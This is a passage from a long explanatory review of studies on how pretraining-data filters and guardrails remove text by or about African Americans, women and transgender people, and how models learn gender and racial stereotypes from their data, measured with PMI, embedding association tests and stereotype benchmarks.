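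They also estimated where the pages were hosted. Just over half were in the United States. Nigeria, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, hosted 0.03% as many pages as the US. Many Nigerian sites probably use foreign servers, so this figure understates how much Nigerians contributed, but foreign hosting is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

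C4's filter is unusually crude, so its figures might not apply to other corpora. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier on 12 open corpora. They searched eight in full and a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the four largest. The table shows the range of results.

| Corpus | Share of documents the classifier labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
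| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% (± 0.09) |

The highest share of AAL is about 200 times the lowest, and datasets with stricter filtering generally contain less of it. RedPajama-v2 has had little filtering. FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational, and its share of AAL is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because they expect educational text to contain little everyday language.

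The word list removed over a third of the AAL documents from C4, but even in the version made without the list, they were only about one in 900 documents. Most of the scarcity must therefore come from C4's other rules or from the crawl itself. The right share is also unclear. Not all Black Americans speak AAL, and those who do may write standard English on a website. Nobody has measured how much of the public web is in AAL.

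#### How much of it is really AAL?

The classifier was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages, so Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL with some linguistics training to judge 1,054 texts from C4 that it had labelled as AAL. They found no identifiable features of AAL in 55% of the texts that the classifier had given a 50–60% probability of being AAL. That share rose to 77% for texts given a probability above 90%. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

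The shares in the table are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a factor of two or more, although the classifier may also miss AAL in pages that are mostly in standard English. The C4 audit used the same classifier, so its 42% removal rate has the same weakness. The Shutterstock list contains a spelling of the N-word that is common in rap lyrics, so a page that quotes lyrics could easily be both classified as AAL and removed by the filter.

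The removal rate is uncertain, but two other results suggest that the list removes real AAL more often than other text. The annotators found AAL more often in the texts the list had removed than in those it had left. All 17 grammatical constructions that a second program detects, such as "he be driving", were also less frequent after filtering.

Much of the African American Language (AAL) that remains in C4 is a poor sample of how people speak. About 12% of the documents labelled as AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Annotators thought 51% of the texts in which they found features of AAL were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and the rest included posts from companies' social media accounts that imitated Black slang to sell things.

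The annotators also judged whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to produce each text, and whether the text reinforced a stereotype. They rated 28.9% of the AAL texts in the filtered version of C4 as inappropriate and 24.5% as stereotyping. These figures are much weaker evidence than the others because the annotators rarely agreed on which texts belonged in each category. Cohen's kappa was only 0.19 for appropriateness, and agreement on stereotyping was no better than chance. "Inappropriate" also covers more than racism. One example is a text in which a music fan uses self-censored swear words.

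#### Sixteen filters tested on the same texts

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters that developers have used or evaluated, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality filters. They took texts from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier had labelled with at least 80% probability, half as AAL and half as white-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored the AAL texts lower on average, which makes those texts more likely to be discarded. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters trained on Wikipedia.

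The lower scores do not establish that most filters penalise the dialect. The team selected texts with a high classifier probability of AAL, but in C4 the annotators found AAL in only 23% to 31% of such texts. If the RedPajama-v2 texts are similar, many are lists of search terms, which a quality filter should score badly. The AAL texts were also shorter on average. A lower average score also does not show how many texts a developer would lose, since that depends on the threshold.

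A second experiment avoids the first of these problems by using AAL from known sources: transcripts of recorded conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the highest scores to the transcripts, which are the closest of the three to everyday speech. This suggests that many filters react to lyrics and internet slang at least as much as to AAL grammar. The transcripts' high scores don't help much in practice because few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

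### Seven filters and the people they remove

The AAL studies look at who wrote the text, whereas *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) looks at whom it is about. Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. They used a program to find people's names and matched these to Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to get each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The samples averaged 128,025 mentions of people. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

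| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list (slurs) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
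| Quality filter, similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter, similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women at a higher rate than men, except Perspective, which removed almost nothing and hardly differed between groups. Both quality filters removed men at a higher rate than women, and on a much larger scale. Removal rates showed no consistent pattern by origin. The Shutterstock list removed Western people at higher rates than post-colonial people of the same gender, while the Hatebase list did the reverse.

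Women accounted for only about 21.5% of the mentions in the unfiltered text. The Shutterstock word list would lower that to about 21.2%, and the Reddit-based quality filter would raise it to about 24.7%. So the word list makes the shortage of women slightly worse, but nearly all of the shortage existed before any filtering. Part of the shortage may come from the method, because the study could count only people with a Wikidata entry, and Wikidata has entries for more men than women.

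Pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women, although it isn't among the most common occupations of the women in the full samples. For men, the occupations removed were much the same as those in the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing text related to pornography is not necessarily bad. But it lowers the number of women in the corpus, and nobody is adding text about other women to make up for it.

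Other removals look like mistakes. "Married to" was among the five phrases that most often triggered the Hatebase list, which is supposed to catch slurs. One of the most common matches for the Shutterstock list was "dick", so the list may have removed text about some men only because they had that name.

The harm filters also differ in what they flag. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The quality filters are no substitute for them. The Wikipedia-based one removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flagged as harmful, so relying on it to clean up a corpus would slightly raise the concentration of harmful text. The study does not establish why the quality filters remove more mentions of men.

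### Most developers do not say what they removed

The choice of filter can reverse the effect, so outsiders need to know which one a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets, from BERT in 2019 to models released in late 2024. Their summary table lists 37 models, and the reports for ten of them don't mention any filter for harmful content. These ten include GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and Amazon's Nova. Their developers may still have filtered the data without reporting it.

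Developers that do mention a filter often say little about it. Google's Gemini report, for instance, states only that the company removes harmful content "based on our policies". Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers did not release the scripts another team would need to repeat the filtering, and that developers tended to disclose less in recent reports than in those from a few years earlier. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, similarly notes that developers who report filtering for safety do not describe their methods or how much they removed.

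A few developers are more open. The Allen Institute for AI published the toxicity classifier for Dolma, its open corpus, and checked how the classifier treated different varieties of English. Regulation may lead others to be more open too. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) notes that the EU's AI Act calls for providers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from and how they looked for bias in it. The paper proposes that auditors ask who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated.

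### Are filters and guardrails harder on women and transgender people?

If a pretraining filter removes much of the text about a group, a guardrail may also block text about that group when the model is in use. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl to see whether both affected the same groups. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from academic research. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

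| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Hatebase word list | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT (hate-speech classifier) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |

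All three guardrails flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, and mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. Among the filters, only the Shutterstock list showed a large gap. The other three filters flagged mentions of transgender people no more often than mentions of cisgender people, so the paper's conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups is too strong.

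The percentages also don't measure the chance that a filter will remove an ordinary mention of a transgender person. In the seven-filter test, the same Shutterstock list removed only 2% to 4% of mentions. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated their rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, but the rates don't quite fit that description. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to about 77%.

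Looking only at flagged sentences can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, 8 of them because of the word list, and 100 of 1,000 about another group, 50 of them because of the word list. The word list accounts for 80% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50% of those about the second, although it removed over six times as many sentences about the second. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that flagged sentences about transgender people tend to contain sexual vocabulary, but it does not show how much more often filters remove mentions of transgender people from a corpus. Measuring that would require a count of all the sentences that mention them.

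The most extreme result concerns Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned the region or its people, Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, against a Llama Guard average of 26.2% for other regions. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences. The paper gives no explanation and no sample size for the region, beyond a minimum of 50 sentences. (The Hatebase list flagged 0.2%, which is possible only with at least 400.)

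The 99% rate may come from a few pornographic sites that repeated the same phrases with nationalities as search terms, much as "Latina" appeared beside pornographic terms in LAION-400M's captions. This is more likely than a varied set of pages in which almost nobody mentioned Central Americans without using a word from a list of obscenities. If the sentences did come from such sites, the filters correctly flagged them and the finding is mainly about how the web sexualises Central American women, but confirming this would require reading the sentences.

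#### Would people have removed the same sentences?

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, flagged a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

These percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so at least one system had to differ from the human verdict on each of those sentences. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with only a moderate kappa of 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues think two annotators are enough to show that people often disagree with the systems, but too few to capture how judgements vary between cultures. The guardrails were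 also tested on isolated sentences from web pages, although developers build them to check conversations with a chatbot.

### Removing abuse without removing the people it targets

Word-list filters aimed at abuse can remove the speech of the people who suffer it. A woman may have to repeat a harasser's words to describe the messages he sent her, and the filter then discards her description along with the harassment. It also discards a Black speaker's friendly use of a reclaimed slur, because it checks only for the word, not who is speaking. A group that receives a lot of abuse may lose the most text. Platforms face the same problem when they moderate users' posts.

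Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using word lists to filter web text. The lists are a poor tool, and they also miss much of what they are meant to remove, including misspelled words, words masked with asterisks, and contempt expressed without rude words. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found that Common Crawl still contained hate speech and sexually explicit material after filtering. But without the list, C4 would have included some 30 million more pages, about nine million of them largely sexual if the audit's sample is representative. Some of those pages probably describe women in the same way as the worst captions in LAION's datasets.

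A classifier that considers context should do better than a list, and the toxicity classifiers in the seven-filter test did remove far fewer mentions of people. But a classifier still needs labels, and the students' comments show how hard it can be to agree on them. The students marked 41 sentences for removal, including an advert for webcam performers, because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities. They marked 22 others to keep, including a very similar advert for call girls in Hyderabad, because removing them would make sex workers less visible. A filter trained on these labels would have to learn a distinction that even the annotators might struggle to explain.

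Members of a group do not always want datasets to keep more of their writing. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAL without its speakers' consent could threaten their privacy, and that adding more lyrics and imitations could make a model's AAL more of a caricature. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in standard English. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand AAL, which requires some AAL in the training data.

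Developers could avoid some of these losses without settling these questions. Removing only the offending passage instead of the whole page would have saved much of the medical and legal text that C4 lost. Stranisci and colleagues suggest publishing, with each word list, how often it flags text about different groups. These rates would not show developers where to set the threshold, but they would probably lead developers to reject a list that discards biographies for containing "married to".

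## How a model turns patterns in the data into stereotypes

A language model learns from the filtered text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next token is, given the words so far. Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 80% of them and "he" in the rest. After each guess, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 1 bit. The average is 0.72 bits, the lowest possible, if the model gives "she" 80%, and 0.92 bits if it gives "she" 95%. The model therefore minimizes its penalty by reproducing the proportions in the corpus, whether they come from grammar, geography or prejudice.

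A good model also uses context. If the nurse is called David in an earlier sentence, "he" becomes far more likely and the general association hardly matters. The association has the most influence when the text leaves gender open, for example when someone asks for a story about a nurse.

CLIP is trained on batches of pictures with captions. Each training step moves a picture's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, signs that a picture shows a woman help match it to the right caption, so the embedding of "nurse" ends up closer to those of pictures of women in general. An image generator learns to produce a picture that fits a caption. When a prompt mentions only a nurse, the generator still has to give the nurse a particular appearance, which depends on the pictures that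 had similar captions in training.

### Putting a number on an association

Take 10,000 captioned pictures, of which 4,000 show only women and 6,000 show only men. The word "nurse" appears in 200 of the captions.

| Caption | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "nurse" | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not contain "nurse" | 3,840 | 5,960 | 9,800 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The simplest measure is the female share, which is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the overlap with what chance would give. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits:

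PMI(women, nurse) = log₂ [ 0.016 / (0.4 × 0.02) ] = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Women therefore appear with "nurse" twice as often as they would if gender and the word were independent. Men appear with it a third as often as they would under independence, so the same calculation for them gives log₂ (0.004 / 0.012), or about −1.6 bits.

A word can count as biased on one of the two measures but not on the other. If a word's pictures are half women and half men, its female share is 50%, but its PMI with women is 0.32 bits, because women make up only 40% of this dataset. PMI is also unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs in just three captions, all of women, has a PMI of 1.32 bits, which is higher than that of "nurse" and could easily be due to chance.

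Counting words in text can also mislead because people often don't mention gender when it is the one readers expect. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Somebody who counted only such phrases would conclude that "nurse" is a more masculine word than "quarterback". Captioned pictures partly avoid this problem because the picture shows a person even if the caption doesn't mention gender.

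### Gender in word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word embeddings, which give every word a fixed list of numbers (a vector) learned from the words that occur around it. Two words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if they rarely occur together, so "nurse" can end up closer to "she" than to "he" despite mentions of male nurses in the data.

Developers liked these embeddings partly because simple arithmetic could solve analogies. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so a program can work out that man is to king as woman is to queen. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The embedding was trained on Google News articles, and they note that one might have expected less bias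 in text written largely by professional journalists.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" measured gender bias in a word embedding trained on news articles. It took the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" as a direction and checked how far each occupation lay along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege at the male end. Ten crowdworkers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions. This moderate correlation suggests that the embedding's associations only partly match the stereotypes people recognise. A second embedding, made with a different algorithm from a web crawl, ranked the occupations similarly (a correlation of 0.81), so the result is unlikely to be specific to one news archive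 or one method.

The researchers also had a program search for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". At least half of the crowdworkers judged 72 of the 150 best pairs to be appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 to be stereotypes, such as sewing and carpentry. Because the program searched for the most gendered pairs, 29 in 150 is not the rate of stereotypes in the embedding as a whole. Most of the 327 occupations measured leaned only slightly toward one gender, though a few leaned strongly. The average overlap across all 327 with a gender direction built from ten word pairs like "she" and "he" was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

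Associations can also pass through words that are not gendered by definition. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. This link would remain even if someone deleted "he", "she" and every other gendered word from the embedding, which is one reason removing bias from embeddings turned out to be difficult.

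In the paper's hypothetical example of how such an association could affect someone, two computer science students have web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. A search engine that uses the embedding to measure relevance would rank John's page higher for a query about computer science students, because the embedding puts computing terms closer to male names. The embedding may reflect a real gender gap in the field, but that gap is not evidence that Mary's page is less relevant.

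### The association test

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted psychology's Implicit Association Test into a general measure of such associations (*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*). The original test uses people's reaction times to estimate how closely they associate two ideas. The adapted version uses the distance between embeddings instead.

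Their test needs two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the example of "programmer" and "engineer" against "nurse" and "teacher" as targets, with "he" and "man" against "she" and "woman" as attributes. For each target word w, the association with the attribute sets A and B is:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine similarity of w to the words in A) − (mean cosine similarity of w to the words in B)

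Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The test divides the difference between the two target sets' average associations by the standard deviation, so that results from different embeddings are comparable. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles the target words between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original one.

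Caliskan and colleagues applied this to a standard embedding that, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), was trained on 840 billion words of text. They reproduced a range of biases known from the psychological test. Words for male relatives, such as "brother" and "father", were closer to words about science than female words were. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same racial bias using a much larger vocabulary of emotional words. The 2018 paper found no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names, but as with LAION's captions, a test of positive and negative tone can miss a bias that a test of roles would find.

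People take the Implicit Association Test partly because it can reveal attitudes they wouldn't state. But an embedding learns from what people chose to write, including openly prejudiced text, so *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the embedding test measures explicit and implicit bias together, without separating them.

A version of the test also works for CLIP, with pictures of people in place of the attribute words. For a category c, such as "nurse", a set F of pictures of women and a set M of pictures of men:

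d(c) = [ mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M ] / standard deviation of the similarities of c to all the pictures

If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.25 to pictures of women and 0.23 to pictures of men, and the standard deviation is 0.02, then d is 1. The value is positive when the category leans female and negative when it leans male.

### Does the data predict the model's bias?

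For years researchers could show that both datasets and models were skewed, but they had little direct evidence connecting the two at scale. Many used US employment figures as a stand-in for the training data. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M, so they could compare the data with models directly.

The researchers collected 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two existing lists. For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. To avoid the problem with rare words, they dropped any that appeared fewer than 100 times, which left 2,261 words from the larger list and 356 from the smaller. They then used the formula above to measure the bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, using three different sets of pictures of women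 and men.

For the image generators, they gave versions 1.1 and 1.4 of Stable Diffusion the prompt "A picture of a" followed by each of 3,710 words. They kept only pictures of exactly one person whose perceived gender was clear, and stopped when they had 100 per word or had made 500 attempts. At 100 pictures per word from each version, the planned total was 742,000.

| Model | Correlation with the data | R² |
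|---|---|---|
| CLIP, three sets of test pictures | 0.75, 0.80 and 0.84 | 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

These are strong relationships for such a simple predictor. They held across 12 CLIP models, though they were weaker for the smaller word list, which includes more adjectives and other terms that captions often use for things other than people. The highest figure for CLIP came from test pictures taken from LAION, and the lower two came from outside datasets. The measured link between data and model therefore depends partly on which test pictures the researcher uses.

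#### What R² does and doesn't mean

An R² of 0.64 means that a best-fit straight line based on each word's female share in the data predicts the model's bias with 64% less squared error than guessing the average bias for every word. It measures how well the data predict differences in bias between words. Girrbach and colleagues summarise their result as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from co-occurrence, which is easy to misread as the data causing 60–70% of the bias.

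A shift that affects every word equally doesn't change R². If a generator drew women 20 percentage points less often than they appear in the data for every word, R² would still be 1. R² therefore doesn't measure whether a model exaggerates the bias in its data.

A dataset can also predict a model's bias without having caused it. These versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, not from LAION-400M, where the counts came from. Girrbach and colleagues reasonably expected the two datasets to have similar contents, and the prediction worked about as well as it did for CLIP. Probably any large collection of English captions would show more women than men as nurses. These versions also interpret prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is closed, so some of the bias may have come from there.

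The labels are another possible weakness, because one of the three models that helped create the gender labels for LAION-400M also labeled the gender of the people in the generated pictures. If that model tends to mislabel women in overalls as men, it would do so in both the training data and the generated pictures, which would raise the correlation slightly.

The data probably still matter. The training procedure gives a clear reason to expect the link, and the correlation is about as strong as could be expected from a count of captions. However, the experiment lacks a comparison with models retrained on altered captions.

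The rest of the variation may come from indirect associations through other words, as with "receptionist" and "softball", from the way training works, or from measurement error. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points, so the shape of the relationship explains little of the remaining variation.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions connected these words with people who were not white. The experiment does not show whether captions that link Middle Eastern men with crime words lead a model to make the same link. Under-representation is itself a bias, and it also causes this gap in the evidence.

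### When a language model picks up stereotypes

Text models show a similar correlation. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found that the gender balance of occupations in a sample of the Dolma corpus correlated strongly with the balance in text written by OLMo 7B, a model trained on Dolma.

That comparison used a finished model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how the bias develops, using more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most came from OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and from Pythia, an older family of open models.

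They used two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Each consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, so that one expresses a stereotype and the other its opposite. In one pair, Italy is full of lazy people in one sentence and diligent people in the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference. The table shows the CrowS-Pairs scores of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

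| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

Nearly all of the rise happened in the first 7% of pretraining, and about two thirds of it in the first 0.5%. The model was learning to predict ordinary text over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the two happen together because the model learns a stereotype the same way it learns any other frequent combination of words.

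To check this, they measured the PMI between the key words of each pair in a sample of the model's own training corpus, counting two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. For the Italian example:

ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

A positive ΔPMI means that the corpus favours the stereotype. The researchers then tested whether the model favoured the stereotype more on pairs with a higher ΔPMI, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no relationship before training. By step 2,000, about a thousandth of the way through pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, the relationship was positive on both tests and for both model families, and it lasted through post-training.

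This is better evidence than a correlation in a finished model, because the relationship is absent at the start and appears as the model learns. The early timing is not very surprising. A model can't favour the stereotyped version of a sentence because of its meaning until it can make sense of the sentence, so the score has to rise at about the time the model learns to handle language. The score then stays almost flat for the remaining 93% of pretraining, which is more informative than the early rise.

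### What the stereotype tests measure

The first row of the table is a reason to doubt these tests. Before training, a model's parameters are random, so an unbiased test should show it favouring the stereotyped sentence in about 50% of pairs. In the pairs on religion, the untrained model favoured it only 21% of the time.

The adjustment for length is probably responsible. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, and the test divides the logarithm of each sentence's probability by its number of bytes, which is roughly its number of letters. A sentence with longer tokens therefore gets a better score. If one sentence has "Jewish" where the other has "Christian", and each word is a single token, the sentence with "Christian" will score better because it has more letters. The pairs on sexual orientation also started far below 50%, at 28%, which would fit with "straight"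 being longer than "gay".

The model's score for religion moved a long way toward stereotypes from where it started, but its final value of 44% would normally count as a slight lean against them. The usual practice of judging bias by a score's distance from 50% can therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

Some of the categories are also very small. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs but only 72 on physical appearance, so a single pair changes that category's score by 1.4 percentage points. StereoSet has 79 items on religion. The larger categories also contain odd items. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) gives one in which Ethiopians are either "very thin and good at distance running" or "fat and unathletic". A model could favour the first because it has learned that Ethiopia produces many champion runners, which isn't the same as applying that description to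 all Ethiopians. A simpler item offers a choice between calling a Hispanic person "dirty" and "clean", and the result depends partly on how common each word is in general.

A third test, BBQ, avoids some of these problems by asking multiple-choice questions, but the smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick the same letter regardless of the question. Because BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the three letters, such a model gets a bias score near zero. Yahia and colleagues therefore warn that BBQ scores may be unreliable early in training. The tests are still useful for comparing checkpoints of one model, because most of these faults stay constant between checkpoints, but they are much less suitable for establishing that a model is fair.

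### Twenty-five datasets with similar results

Choosing a different corpus might reduce the stereotypes a model learns. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size and design, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different dataset or mixture. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. The models trained on C4, Dolma and FineWeb-Edu, which differ widely in how much African American Language they contain, scored 58.2%, 56.2% and 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs. A model can evidently learn the usual stereotypes about people from a dataset that leaves out a group's writing.

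Changes to the data had inconsistent effects. Leaving Reddit out of Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but one race score rose and the other fell. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by one quality score raised the CrowS-Pairs result by 3.7 points for one dataset and lowered it by 1.9 for another. The model trained on text very strictly filtered for educational content had the lowest CrowS-Pairs score, 52.0%, and the third-lowest StereoSet score, 60.0%, which was still well above 50%.

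Many of these differences may be noise. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten Pythia models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet, compared with 1.8 and 1.1 across the 25 datasets. On physical appearance, scores differed by as much as 19 points between seeds. The Pythia models were smaller, but if seeds matter as much for the larger ones, chance would account for about half of the variance between datasets. Because each dataset had only one model, the effect of the dataset can't be separated from chance for any particular result.

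All 25 datasets consisted largely of English text from the web, and none was designed to weaken stereotypes. The result suggests that ordinary filtering does little to weaken them, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately rebalanced how a corpus describes women or Black people.

### What post-training changes

OLMo 2 1B had the same overall CrowS-Pairs score after post-training as at the end of pretraining, although its race score fell by about three points and its gender score rose by one. Yahia and colleagues also tested whether post-training had changed how three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, represent stereotypes internally. They added noise to the model's representation of the group in a sentence, which disrupts its preference, then restored the internal state at one point and measured how much of the preference returned. In the post-trained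 model, a state copied from the pretrained model restored the preference about as well as the model's own state did, and vice versa.

Stereotypes don't seem to be confined to a few removable parts of a model. In D'Souza's thesis, a classifier used the internal states of Llama 3.2 1B to distinguish stereotyped sentences from their opposites with 80% accuracy. Without the most informative 5% or so of the neurons it used, the classifier did no better than chance. But when D'Souza switched off the top-ranked neurons in the model itself, its average StereoSet score fell only from 58.2% to 57.7%, presumably because many other neurons carry the same information.

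In tests by Yahia and colleagues, standard post-training, which mostly teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, left these scores almost unchanged. They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but that goes further than their evidence, because they did not test post-training aimed at reducing stereotypes. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots are believed to have. The scores also rely on the probability of a sentence, which is only indirectly related to what a chatbot would write in answer to a question.

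*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a larger change in what models write. Four successive versions of Olmo 3 7B wrote 9,600 short stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't specify the worker's gender. A separate model inferred the gender from names, titles and pronouns. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. If the pretrained model had written about a woman half the time, the final version would have done so about three quarters of the time.

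The models wrote about women more often than US employment figures would suggest in all but the most male-dominated occupations. Job stereotypes still persisted, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics almost never women. Post-training increased the share of women in most occupations but did not remove the differences between occupations. That increase is compatible with the flat scores on CrowS-Pairs, which compares pairs of sentences and would not necessarily register a change in a character's default gender.

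The first of the three increases is less certain than it looks, because some of it may come from a difference in prompts. The pretrained model can't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, but asked the later versions to write about somebody. The later versions all had the same prompt, but the confidence intervals for their ratios overlap heavily, so the steady rise across them could be partly chance.

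Post-training also affected the content of the stories. When the prompt stated the character's gender, every stage made stories about men more varied than the pretrained model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage and not statistically significant after the other two. A user who asked for a hundred stories would get a narrower range of women's lives than of men's, though a reader wouldn't notice this from any one story.

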